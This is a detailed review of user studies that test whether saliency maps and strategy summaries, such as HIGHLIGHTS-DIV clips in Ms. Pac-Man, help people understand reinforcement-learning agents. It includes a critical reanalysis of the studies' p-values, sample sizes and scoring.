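Part of the flicker came from the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, which does not draw every object in every frame. Objects blinked when the frames were all shown in order, and people in the pilot studies complained. Giving each pixel the brighter of its values in the current and previous frames fixed this but left small errors, such as red pills showing through blue ghosts.

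LRP-argmax produces four saliency maps per decision, one for each frame in the agent's input. Huber and colleagues turned these maps into an overlay.

1. They rescaled the four maps together, so that the lowest value among them became 0 and the highest became 1.
2. They put the map for the newest frame over that frame, which is the moment of the decision.
3. For the three frames in between, they showed a blend of the previous decision's map and the next one.
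4. They added the result to the green channel of the picture and played it at 30 frames a second.

The blending is reasonable, because the agent makes no new decision during those three frames. But the viewer sees only the map for the newest frame, and so misses any relevance that fell on the three older frames, which carry the information about movement. Huber also lists as an advantage of LRP that a brighter map means a higher Q-value. Rescaling removes this property, so a state with a Q-value of 5 can look as bright as one with a Q-value of 231.

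A smaller complication is that added green looks green on a dark background but yellow on a red ghost, so the same relevance can appear in different colours. Green was still a sensible choice for this game. Greydanus and colleagues normally showed the policy map in blue, but switched to green for Ms. Pac-Man because it was easier to see. Huber and colleagues excluded colour-blind people from their study.

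At thirty frames a second and one decision every four frames, the viewer sees 7.5 new saliency maps a second. Five clips of 2.8 seconds each, separated by one-second black screens, show 105 maps in 14 seconds of play.

People shift their gaze only about three or four times a second, which allows perhaps 50 glances in those 14 seconds. Some of these must go to Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts and the pills, because the viewer needs to see them to interpret the green areas. Even a very attentive viewer will therefore miss most of the maps. It helps that neighbouring decisions often have similar maps and that LRP-argmax maps are sparse, usually with one bright area to find instead of ten. Participants could also pause the video, which was the only way to see a single decision's map, unblended, for longer than a thirtieth of a second.

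## What people learned from saliency maps alone

Several research groups tested saliency maps of game-playing agents on people before anyone combined the maps with strategy summaries. The maps helped most when two agents behaved alike and people had to work out what each one relied on. They helped much less when people had to predict the agent's next move, and some kinds of map made people perform worse.

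### Two agents that play alike

The clearest benefit appeared in a small test by Greydanus and colleagues. They trained two agents to copy an expert at Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. One agent's screen included pixels that revealed the expert's next move. The other's had random values in the same place, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both agents scored at or above the human benchmark, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. But the agent that relied on the hints would probably fail without them.

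Thirty-one students at Oregon State University watched videos of the two agents without saliency maps and answered multiple-choice questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with maps and answered again.

| Answer | Videos alone | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that learned from the game (correct) | 11 people (35.5%) | 18 people (58.1%) |
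| The agent that read the hints | 15 people (48.4%) | 8 people (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 people (16.1%) | 5 people (16.1%) |

Participants generally explained their switch by saying that the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots", meaning the hint pixels. Answers changed even more when students were asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Before seeing the maps, 21 of the 31 students thought the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball, but with the maps, 21 named the hint pixels.

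The design has a serious weakness, because every participant saw the plain videos first and there was no control group. Showing people the same clips again with a coloured overlay suggests that they missed something, and a second viewing might itself change some answers. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have measured the effect of the second viewing. The weakness matters most for the choice of the sounder agent, where the whole effect is a net shift of seven people. It matters less for the hint pixels, because a second look at the plain video would probably not lead two thirds of the group to name them.

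For the agent that learned from the game, the number of people who named the ball fell from 13 to 10 after they saw the saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the maps showed the agent following the paddle, the ball and the bricks at once, while the question asked for one main item.

Even with a cue this easy to spot, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the sounder agent after seeing the maps.

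### Predicting Pac-Man's next move

Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people at the University of Pittsburgh harder questions. The study used the team's own object saliency maps, which score whole objects, such as ghosts and pills, instead of patches of the screen.

The first task tested whether people could match maps to the gameplay they came from. In each of 20 trials, participants watched a five-second clip twice, saw three frames of object maps and judged whether the maps belonged to the clip. In half of the trials, the maps came from another clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten, so practice seems to help people read such maps.

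Participants did better as a group than individually. Iyer and colleagues scored each trial by the share of participants who answered "match" and measured how well this score separated true matches from false ones. The result was 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The maps therefore contained information that a typical participant only partly extracted. Participants who answered "match" also had to explain Pac-Man's move. Iyer and colleagues list the agreement between these explanations and the maps as a measure but report no figure for it.

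In the second task, participants predicted Pac-Man's next move. They watched ten new clips, each stopping just before a move the researchers considered crucial. Half of the participants then saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw them as object maps. Both groups chose from the directions open to Pac-Man. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

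That tie is weak evidence about whether adding saliency maps helps, because the map group saw shaded shapes without the maze or a clear indication of what each shape was, while the screenshot group saw everything except the shading. Overlaying the shading on the game picture would have given people both.

The two groups also did well on different moves, with the screenshot group more accurate in one test and the map group more accurate in two. In one of those two, Pac-Man was heading down and could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pills. There, 75% of the screenshot group predicted that she would go for the cherry, as most human players would, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that she would keep going down. The maps had marked the pills as important, so the participants could set aside their own idea of good play.

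The evidence for any single move is weak. The three differences had p-values of 0.007, 0.025 and 0.027, but a strict correction for comparing ten moves would require a value below 0.005. There is better evidence that the advantage of one display over the other depended on the move, because a test across all ten moves found this effect to be significant.

### Describing an agent with maps, reward bars or both

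Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran the most thorough of these experiments. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each quadrant contains an object, such as an enemy fort, a friendly fort, an enemy tank or a town, and the agent has to attack one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harming friends or being damaged itself. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

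Each of the agent's Q-values had six parts, one for each type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The researchers displayed the parts as reward bars, so participants could see what the agent expected to gain and lose from each attack. They made the saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy or lowering an object's health by 30%, and measuring the effect on each part of the Q-value. This gave five kinds of map for every bar, so a decision with four possible attacks and six bars for each could have up to 120 maps.

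The 124 participants were not computer science students and had never taken a course in AI, although 78% had played at least ten hours of strategy games. The researchers divided them into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Everyone went through the same 14 decisions. At each one, participants saw the game map, predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

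Anderson and colleagues scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model. They gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximizing its score, and made small additions for finer points and small deductions for errors.

| Comparison | p-value | Share of the variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 | 5% |
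| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 | 2% |

The last column follows from the published test statistics. Reward bars had a clear but modest effect. Saliency maps had an effect about half as large on this measure, and it was only marginally significant. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither.

The table does not show that the two explanations reinforce each other. With four equal groups, the gap between "both" and "neither" always equals the average effect of the bars plus the average effect of the maps, so two modest effects that add up would produce the same result. Testing for reinforcement would require checking whether the maps helped more among people who also had the bars.

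The content of the descriptions is more informative than the scores. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates had also seen the bars. The flaw was that the agent predicted heavy losses from harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy and would choose to attack a friend only if it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the training method, which based the estimates on a version of the agent that still made random moves and sometimes hit friends.

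People who had seen saliency maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, for example by making suicidal attacks. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps. This is weak evidence, because half of all participants had seen maps, so we would expect seven or eight of the 15 by chance.

The highest-scoring description came from someone with both explanations. This participant worked out that the agent had come to value its own destruction. A weakened tank would eventually be able to attack only friends, so the agent picked the largest enemy bases to take the most damage. Someone who saw only the video would probably not have reached that conclusion.

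### When more explanation made people worse

Adding explanations did not reliably improve people's predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. On four decisions, at least 75% of the people without an explanation predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. On two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing.

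One of those two decisions shows how the explanations could complement each other. Everyone in the group with only reward bars got it wrong. The agent's choice depended mainly on its own health, and Anderson and colleagues think people needed the maps to see how much health mattered. Some people with both explanations got it right, and their comments drew on both. One reasoned that the agent would pick a target that gave it enough benefit while preserving its health.

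On three other decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly predicted which enemy the agent would attack, reasoning that it had the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to account for the agent's own health, whether each target was a friend or an enemy, and the targets' health, and predicted wrongly. Another complained that it was confusing to find the main factor with the maps and bars together.

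Response times show a similar pattern. Anderson and colleagues took the average time of the group with no explanation and added the extra time that the map group and the bar group each needed. The group with both explanations took longer than this sum on every decision. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, adds that the combined explanation imposed a disproportionately high mental load, as measured by a standard workload questionnaire.

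These people had several minutes to study a still picture, so overload is at least as plausible for viewers of a saliency video.

Scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong might have hidden a benefit, so Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with partial credit in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. At the first decision, for example, the agent's four Q-values were 31, −28, −284 and −313. Predicting the second-best attack was off by 59 points and predicting the third-best was off by 315, but a right-or-wrong score counts both as equally wrong. The four groups still did not differ significantly, whether the researchers measured errors by rank (p = 0.59) or by value (p = 0.87).

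Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 86 people predicted the moves of an agent playing a larger version of noughts and crosses. Each of eight groups saw a different combination of three kinds of explanatory chart, from none to all three. The charts showed how the agent scored each square. On the first of four predictions, one group with two charts chose significantly worse squares than the others (p = 0.042). This is weak support for overload, because the groups had only about 11 people each and the other three predictions showed no such effect. No combination of charts led to significantly better predictions.

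### Maps that mislead

In Anderson's study, all the participants who saw maps saw the same kind. Puri and colleagues compared three kinds, including their own, which aims to mark only what mattered for the chosen move. They gave 40 fairly strong chess players 15 puzzles, some without a map and some with a map of the move that the chess engine Stockfish would play.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
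|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The players did best with the maps that Puri and colleagues designed. They did worse with either of the other two kinds of map than with no map. Puri and colleagues say that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They describe the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than nothing, but by their own figures, players did worse with them than with no map. They report no significance tests, though the differences are large.

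The task tested whether players could find a good move, not whether they understood the engine. A map that highlights the pieces involved in the engine's move hints at the solution, so a good map should help even a player who learns nothing about how the engine works. The experiment is more useful as a warning about bad maps, because people appear to treat the highlighted pieces as relevant, and a map that highlights irrelevant pieces misleads them.

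It also limits what one can conclude from a single study of saliency. A null result might mean that people cannot use saliency maps in general, or only that the researchers picked a poor method for making them.

### What people notice and what they can predict

A study of an image classifier separated these two effects more clearly than the game studies did. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For every image, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers. Half also saw saliency maps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods to which LRP-argmax belongs. Nobody saw a map of the image they had to make a prediction about.

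People with saliency maps correctly predicted whether the network would detect the animal in 60.7% of images, against 55.1% for people without maps (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one image out of 14. Both groups did worse than they would have by always answering "yes". The network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 images, so that strategy would have scored 71%.

The maps had a much larger effect on which features people thought the network was sensitive to. Of the features listed by participants with maps, 83.9% were things that a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or outlines, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. This is not necessarily an improvement. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that contrast or lighting may also influence the network, and a map cannot highlight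 them because they have no particular location in the image.

The difference between the two results makes sense. Someone who knows that a network looks at a horse's legs still can't tell how much its score would fall if the legs were hidden, or whether it would recognize a different horse in a different pose. Likewise, knowing that a Pac-Man agent attends to a ghost isn't enough to predict where the agent will go next. But seeing where an agent looks is nearly enough to determine whether it reads hint pixels.

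*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and found a similar split. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 55.3% found some benefit, 29.8% found some harm and 70.2% found no effect on at least one measure. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Benefits were more common when the task was about the AI, such as detecting its biases, than when people had to classify the image themselves. In tasks about the AI, the maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. Müller left out studies of video, so the review is indirect evidence about agents that play games.

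Newer work on agents has seldom repeated the harder tests. Beylier and colleagues observe that researchers typically make maps for a single agent in a few states and then interpret them by eye. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduced a new saliency method for game agents and included a human study, in which participants answered yes or no to whether a map seemed reasonable and agreed with their own understanding. These answers measure how plausible a map looks. In the Pac-Man clip with the cherry, most people would have found a map that highlighted the cherry the most plausible, even though it would have been wrong.

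### The states behind the results

The results also depend on which states people saw. Puri and colleagues used chess puzzles, which are positions with a tactic to find. Iyer and colleagues stopped their clips at crucial moves but did not define "crucial". Maps helped on some of these moves and screenshots on others, so a different ten moves could have favoured either group. Anderson and colleagues avoided the problem by showing all 14 decisions in a run they had arranged to include both varied and similar situations, but showing every decision is impossible for an agent that makes thousands.

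Alqaraawi and colleagues used an explicit rule to pick the training images that the network represented most similarly to the test image, in a fixed mix of six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Their pilot studies had shown that people given too many examples looked at only a random few. They also found that maps of misses were nearly useless, because a map can highlight evidence for a horse but not a lack of evidence. They called the choice of examples under-explored and knew of only two earlier works on it, neither of which suited their study.

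Choosing clips carefully matters less for a fault like the one Greydanus and colleagues planted, because the agent attended to the hint pixels throughout the game and almost any clip would show this. But an agent that ignores ghosts only when it is near a power pill would look normal in most clips, with or without a saliency map.

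## The Ms. Pac-Man study that tested both together

The earlier tests of saliency maps did not vary which moments people saw. Huber and colleagues varied both the choice of moments and whether people saw saliency maps. Half the people in their study watched clips picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other half watched random clips. Within each half, some people also saw saliency maps laid over the video. Everyone then answered the same questions about the same three agents.

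### Three agents with different rewards

To test whether people could tell agents apart, the researchers needed agents that played differently for a known reason. They trained three deep Q-networks for 5 million steps each, changing only the reward between them, and kept the best version of each.

| Agent | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Regular | The increase in the game score |
| Power-pill | Only for eating power pills |
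| Fear-ghosts | The increase in the game score, minus 100 whenever a ghost catches Ms. Pac-Man |

To reward the agent for eating power pills, the researchers had to identify them by score, because the training program receives only the score increase over four frames. Ms. Pac-Man always eats an ordinary pill just before a power pill, so that increase can include points from both. The researchers therefore rewarded any increase between 50 and 99 points. An ordinary pill is worth too little to fall in that range, and a cherry or a ghost is worth too much.

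The researchers knew the rewards, which gave them only a partial answer key, because an agent may have learned something other than what its rewards encouraged.

### The participants and the four groups

Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and earlier clients had approved more than 97% of their work. The researchers put each person in one of four groups.

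| | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips |
|---|---|---|
| **No saliency maps** | L (33 people) | H (33 people) |
| **Saliency maps** | L+S (34 people) | H+S (33 people) |

Most participants had last played Pac-Man more than five years earlier. When asked about AI, 104 said they had some experience of it, and 78 ticked "I know AI from the media". The four groups were similar in both respects.

Participants first read the rules of the game, played it themselves and took a quiz. Anyone who got an answer wrong went back to the instructions. Participants then received a second explanation and quiz on the summary videos and, in the L+S and H+S groups, on what the green saliency map overlay meant. They earned $4, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

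### Two tasks and a satisfaction scale

In the retrospection task, participants watched the summary of one agent and described its strategy in a few words. They then ticked up to three objects they thought mattered most to the agent from a list of six: Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They did this for all three agents in random order. Huber and colleagues used the answers to measure each person's mental model of the agents.

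The agent comparison task was meant to measure appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can really do. Participants watched the summaries of two agents and chose the one they would want to play for them. There were three pairs, so someone who guessed would get 1.5 right on average. The correct answer was the agent with the higher average score over its 10,000 recorded steps, and the researchers blacked out the on-screen score. In both tasks, participants also rated their confidence and explained their answers.

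After each task, participants rated statements about the videos on a five-point scale, for example that the videos gave them an idea of the agents' strategies or contained irrelevant details. Groups L and H rated four statements. The saliency groups, L+S and H+S, rated five because they judged the gameplay and the green highlighting separately, so only their average satisfaction includes a rating of the highlighting.

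Huber and colleagues stated four hypotheses:

1. People who see HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips will do better on both tasks, and be more satisfied, than people who see random clips.
2. Saliency maps will also improve performance and satisfaction on both tasks.
3. In the agent comparison task, the choice of clips will matter more than the maps.
4. In the retrospection task, the maps will matter more than the choice of clips. People with maps will more often name Ms. Pac-Man as important, and people with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips will more often name the agents' goals, such as power pills or blue ghosts.

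The fourth hypothesis seems reasonable, since a map shows directly what the agent responds to and a clip does not.

### Who was left out

Participants on Mechanical Turk could skip the videos, so the researchers counted how often each person paused them to screen out people who clicked through without watching. Watching a video to the end counted as one pause, and never pressing play counted as minus one. They dropped anyone with fewer pauses than there were videos (three in the retrospection task and six in the agent comparison task). This removed 5 people from the first task and 11 from the second.

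The researchers decided to check the tasks separately after noticing in the raw data that some people had stopped watching after the first task. That is sensible, but it means they set part of the rule after seeing the data.

Only one set of group sizes after these exclusions fits the reported means and effect sizes: 33 in L, 32 in H, 32 in L+S and 31 in H+S for the retrospection task, and 32, 30, 31 and 29 for the agent comparison task. The calculations below depend on these reconstructed sizes.

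### How the answers were scored

Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the answer key before the study began. It listed a score for every object for each agent, and Huber sets out these scores in his dissertation.

| Object ticked | Power-pill agent | Regular agent | Fear-ghosts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power pills | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary pills | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
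| Ghosts | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Blue ghosts | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cherries | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Anyone who ticked more than three objects scored zero. The maximum total was 7, with 2 points each for the power-pill and regular agents and 3 for the fear-ghosts agent.

Ms. Pac-Man is a correct answer for every agent because the researchers considered her position each agent's main source of information. A participant who ticked only Ms. Pac-Man all three times would score 3 points, more than any group's average. Participants who left her out because she seemed too obvious would lose up to 3 points, however well they understood the agents' goals. In a later experiment, Huber gave participants the point whether or not they ticked her.

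A coder who was not an author identified 67 different ideas in the written descriptions, and the researchers merged these into 16 groups, such as "avoid ghosts" and "eat power pills". For each agent, a group scored one point if it was correct, zero if it was neutral and minus one if it was wrong.

One participant wrote that the agent mainly avoided the ghosts while eating ordinary pills, and that it ate a power pill but never went after the ghosts in the clip. The coder found three ideas in this answer. Huber and colleagues use the answer to illustrate the coding but don't say which agent it described. If it described the power-pill agent, it would score as follows.

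| Idea in the answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes ordinary pills | 0 | Eating them is a by-product of this agent's strategy |
| Avoids ghosts | −1 | The key says that this agent ignores ghosts |
| Does not care about blue ghosts | +1 | The key agrees |
| **Total** | **0** | |

The same answer would also score 0 as a description of the fear-ghosts agent, because avoiding ghosts is correct for that agent and ignoring blue ones is wrong. For the regular agent it would score −2. The coder left out the remark about eating a power pill, although "eat power pills" would have earned another point here. Only one person coded the answers, so we can't tell how often a second coder would have disagreed.

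### The results

| Average result | L | L+S | H | H+S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object selection (best possible 7) | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Agent comparison, share correct | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Strategy descriptions, three agents together | – | – | 1.50 | 2.13 |
| Satisfaction after the retrospection task (out of 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

On the strategy descriptions, both groups with random clips scored lower than both groups with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

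People who saw random clips without maps chose the better agent 54% of the time (95% confidence interval 45% to 64%), barely better than chance. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did so 70% of the time. They also scored higher on object selection, with 2.5 points compared with 1.5, though 2.5 is only a little over a third of the maximum.

Adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips made almost no difference on these two measures. Adding them to random clips was associated with a better result on one task and a worse result on the other.

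Huber and colleagues found support for their first hypothesis but no significant support for the second. They accepted the third, that the choice of clips would matter more in the agent comparison task, and rejected the fourth.

### What the p-values mean

The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every person in one group with every person in the other and counts who scored higher. For object selection, the 32 people in H and 33 in L made 1,056 pairs. The person from L scored higher in 346.5 of them, counting each tie as half. If the clips made no difference, the expected number would be 528.

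A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large by chance if there is no real difference. A one-sided p-value counts only gaps in the direction the researchers predicted, while a two-sided p-value counts gaps in both directions and is about twice as large. For the 1,056 pairs, a standard approximation gives about 0.009 one-sided and 0.017 two-sided. The published value is 0.008, so the test was one-sided. The other published U values are also consistent with one-sided tests, and Huber says he used one-sided tests in his two later experiments.

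A simpler sign of this is also the published p-value of 0.965 for the effect of saliency maps on object selection with random clips. In a two-sided test, a value that high would mean the two groups scored almost the same, but group L scored 1.5 and group L+S scored 0.73. The p-value is so high because the difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

The table below gives the published p-values, followed in brackets by approximate two-sided values that are not in the paper. "Worse" marks results where the group with maps ranked lower.

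| Measure | Better clips, no maps (H against L) | Better clips, with maps (H+S against L+S) | Maps on random clips (L+S against L) | Maps on HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (H+S against H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object selection | 0.008 (0.016) | 0.00003 (0.00007) | 0.965 (0.07, worse) | 0.514 (0.97) |
| Strategy descriptions | – | – | – | 0.088 (0.18) |
| Satisfaction, retrospection | 0.021 (0.04) | 0.035 (0.07) | 0.677 (0.65, worse) | 0.710 (0.58, worse) |
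| Agent comparison | 0.014 (0.03) | 0.180 (0.36) | 0.062 (0.12) | 0.307 (0.61) |
| Satisfaction, agent comparison | 0.147 (0.29) | 0.235 (0.47) | 0.627 (0.75, worse) | 0.833 (0.33, worse) |

One-sided tests are legitimate when researchers commit to a direction beforehand, as Huber and colleagues did. The choice matters little for the clips, because four of the five significant p-values stay below 0.05 when doubled for a two-sided test, and earlier work had suggested an effect in the same direction.

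The use of one-sided tests matters more for the results on saliency maps. The paper describes two effects as "marginally significant", meaning a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1. Participants made better choices of agent in L+S than in L (0.062) and gave better descriptions in H+S than in H (0.088). Two-sided tests would give about 0.12 and 0.18, which most researchers would not call marginal. Huber and colleagues also point out that 0.088 is close to the 0.086 that Anderson and colleagues found for saliency maps in their strategy game. But Anderson's test was two-sided, so the comparable figure here is about 0.18.

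A one-sided test for benefit also cannot detect harm. Under a two-sided test, the drop in object selection from 1.5 to 0.73 deserves about as much attention as either of the two marginal benefits, but the paper does not discuss it as a possible harm of the maps. Satisfaction was also slightly lower with maps in all four comparisons. None of those differences was close to significant, and the extra question about the green highlighting may explain some of them.

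The same drop affects the study's most impressive number, the p-value of 0.00003 for H+S against L+S. The gap between the two is so wide partly because L+S did so badly. The better clips raised the object score by 1 point without maps and by 1.8 with them.

### How many tests, and how small an effect

The table reports 17 tests, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, and only the comparison of H+S with L+S on object selection would pass. That standard is too strict for the effect of the clips, which the researchers predicted from earlier results, but it is a useful warning about the maps. Nine of the tests concern the maps. If the maps had no effect and these nine tests were independent, at least two would still have p-values below 0.1 about 23% of the time.

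The groups were also small. With 33 people in each, a two-sided test at the usual 0.05 level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a one-sided test has the same chance of detecting about 0.6. A difference of 0.7 standard deviations is roughly 1.1 points in object selection or the descriptions, and 20 percentage points in the agent comparison. When planning his third experiment, Huber similarly calculated that he needed 28 people per group to detect an effect of 0.7.

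The apparent benefits of the maps were smaller than that. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the gain in the descriptions was about 0.4 standard deviations, and the gain in the agent comparison with random clips was slightly smaller. To detect an effect of 0.4 reliably, the study would have needed about 100 people in each group, three times as many as it had.

For people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the 95% interval for the effect of adding saliency maps runs from about −0.7 to +0.8 points in object selection and from about −13 to +15 percentage points in the agent comparison. The better clips themselves improved results by 1 point and 16 percentage points, respectively. The study therefore does not show that saliency maps are useless, because its data are equally compatible with maps that help almost as much as the better clips and maps that do substantial harm.

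### Did the clips matter more than the maps?

Huber and colleagues conclude that, overall, the choice of states mattered more than the inclusion of saliency maps. They compare significant results for the clips with non-significant results for the maps, but the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one is not always significant. The study's design allows a direct test of that difference.

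The average effect of better clips is the mean of H minus L and H+S minus L+S. The average effect of maps is the mean of L+S minus L and H+S minus H. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves the score for H minus the score for L+S, because L and H+S cancel out. So better clips had a larger average effect than maps if people with good clips and no maps did better than people with random clips and maps.

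| | Average effect of better clips | Average effect of maps | Difference (H minus L+S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object selection | +1.4 points | −0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Agent comparison | +11 percentage points | +6 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

In object selection, the clips helped more than the maps by over four times the standard error of the difference, so that conclusion is secure. In the agent comparison, the difference is less than one standard error (p is about 0.4), so the study doesn't show which of the two helped more. The researchers had expected the maps to help more in the retrospection task, where the clips clearly did, and the clips to help more in the agent comparison, where neither clearly did.

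Huber and colleagues stress that the maps helped in the retrospection task only alongside HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and they take this as a sign that maps need well-chosen moments. In object selection, the maps did less badly with good clips than with random ones, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p is about 0.15). In the agent comparison, however, the maps seemed to help only the people with random clips, possibly because those with informative clips had less use for the maps.

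### What the maps did change

Participants' written answers are the clearest evidence that they learned something from the saliency maps. Those in L+S and H+S were more likely to mention that the agent responded mostly to the area around Ms. Pac-Man. One person with maps wrote that the agent seemed to pay attention to the area directly in front of it and partly to the sides. Participants without maps often ticked Ms. Pac-Man too, but they seldom described her surroundings as the agent's source of information. Huber and colleagues suspect they ticked her because she matters to any human player.

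Huber and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the strategy descriptions to this observation. The answer key gives a point for "focus on Ms. Pac-Man" for every agent. If about one person in five in H+S had written it for all three agents and nobody in H had, that would produce the whole gap of 0.63 points.

The gain was therefore real but narrow. The maps were brightest around Ms. Pac-Man, and people who wrote this down were marked correct under the answer key. This shows that viewers can read a saliency map in a moving video, which was not certain beforehand. The maps also gave them information that the clips do not contain. But the maps were brightest around Ms. Pac-Man for all three agents, so noticing this could not help anyone tell them apart.

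The choice of clips affected how well participants identified the agents' goals. Participants in H and H+S identified each agent's specific goal more often than those in L and L+S, both when they ticked objects and when they wrote descriptions. One of them wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" Huber and colleagues therefore describe the two explanations as complementary, since maps show what the agent attends to and summaries show what it is trying to do. The pattern in goal identification fits the more specific predictions in their fourth hypothesis, although they report no significance tests for it.

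### How people used the overlay

In the retrospection task, participants in the L+S and H+S groups referred to the saliency maps' green highlighting in fewer than a third of their justifications. In the agent comparison task, they did so in an even smaller share. Participants in all four groups relied mainly on the gameplay.

People can use information without mentioning it, so this does not prove that they ignored the maps. But it casts some doubt on whether the maps led to the better choices of agent in L+S. If they had, we would expect participants to mention the maps at least somewhat more often in that task, but they mentioned them least there. One participant wrote that the highlights "didn't seem to help much", and another wanted the green area to be bigger or more prominent.

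The groups differed little in confidence, time taken and how often they paused the videos. People in H were slightly more confident and slightly faster in the retrospection task. They also gave more answers without any real justification, averaging 0.66 per person against 0.38 in the next-highest group. This did not happen in the agent comparison task, so it may be due to chance. If it isn't, it fits Amir and Amir's suspicion that a short, striking summary makes people feel they have seen enough.

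### People with AI training

Nineteen participants said they had taken at least one course on AI or did research in the field. They seemed to benefit more from the maps, at least in the agent comparison task, where 17 of them had watched the videos.

| Group | People with AI training | Their average (out of 3) | Average of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| L+S | 4 | 2.25 | 1.9 |
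| H+S | 4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The remaining four, in group L, also did worse than those who had maps. In the retrospection task, the trained participants scored much like everyone else.

A few answers could change these averages. Five people in H made 15 choices between them and got 8 right, and two more correct answers would have raised their average to 2.0, about level with everyone else. Participants also reported their own training, and 14 of the 133 said they did research on AI, a surprisingly large share for an online marketplace. Huber and colleagues had made no prediction about expertise and did not pursue the result because the numbers were too small.

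It still matters because it shaped their later view of saliency maps. In his dissertation, Huber argues that the maps could be a valuable debugging tool for people who know AI. He bases this partly on these participants and partly on pilot studies, where people familiar with reinforcement learning or deep learning found the maps easier to interpret. The argument is plausible, but the study was not designed to test it, and its tasks did not involve finding a fault in an agent.

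### The researchers' verdict and the limits they name

Huber and colleagues describe the results for saliency maps as mixed and conclude that highlighting the relevant pixels is not enough to explain a reinforcement learning agent. They attribute the weak effect mainly to how hard the maps were to follow and interpret in a video. They still favour combining the two kinds of explanation, because the H+S group had the highest scores. The group did score highest on all three performance measures, but it led H by only 0.05 points in object selection and one percentage point in the agent comparison. Its lead was sizeable only in the descriptions, and Huber and colleagues call that lead a trend in a shorter 2022 version of the paper.

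Huber goes further in the dissertation and writes that integrating global and local explanations had no adverse effects. The data show no sign of harm with well-chosen clips, although the intervals are too wide to rule it out. The fall in object selection with random clips is a reason for caution, since a designer who overlays saliency maps on arbitrary footage is building something much closer to L+S than to H+S.

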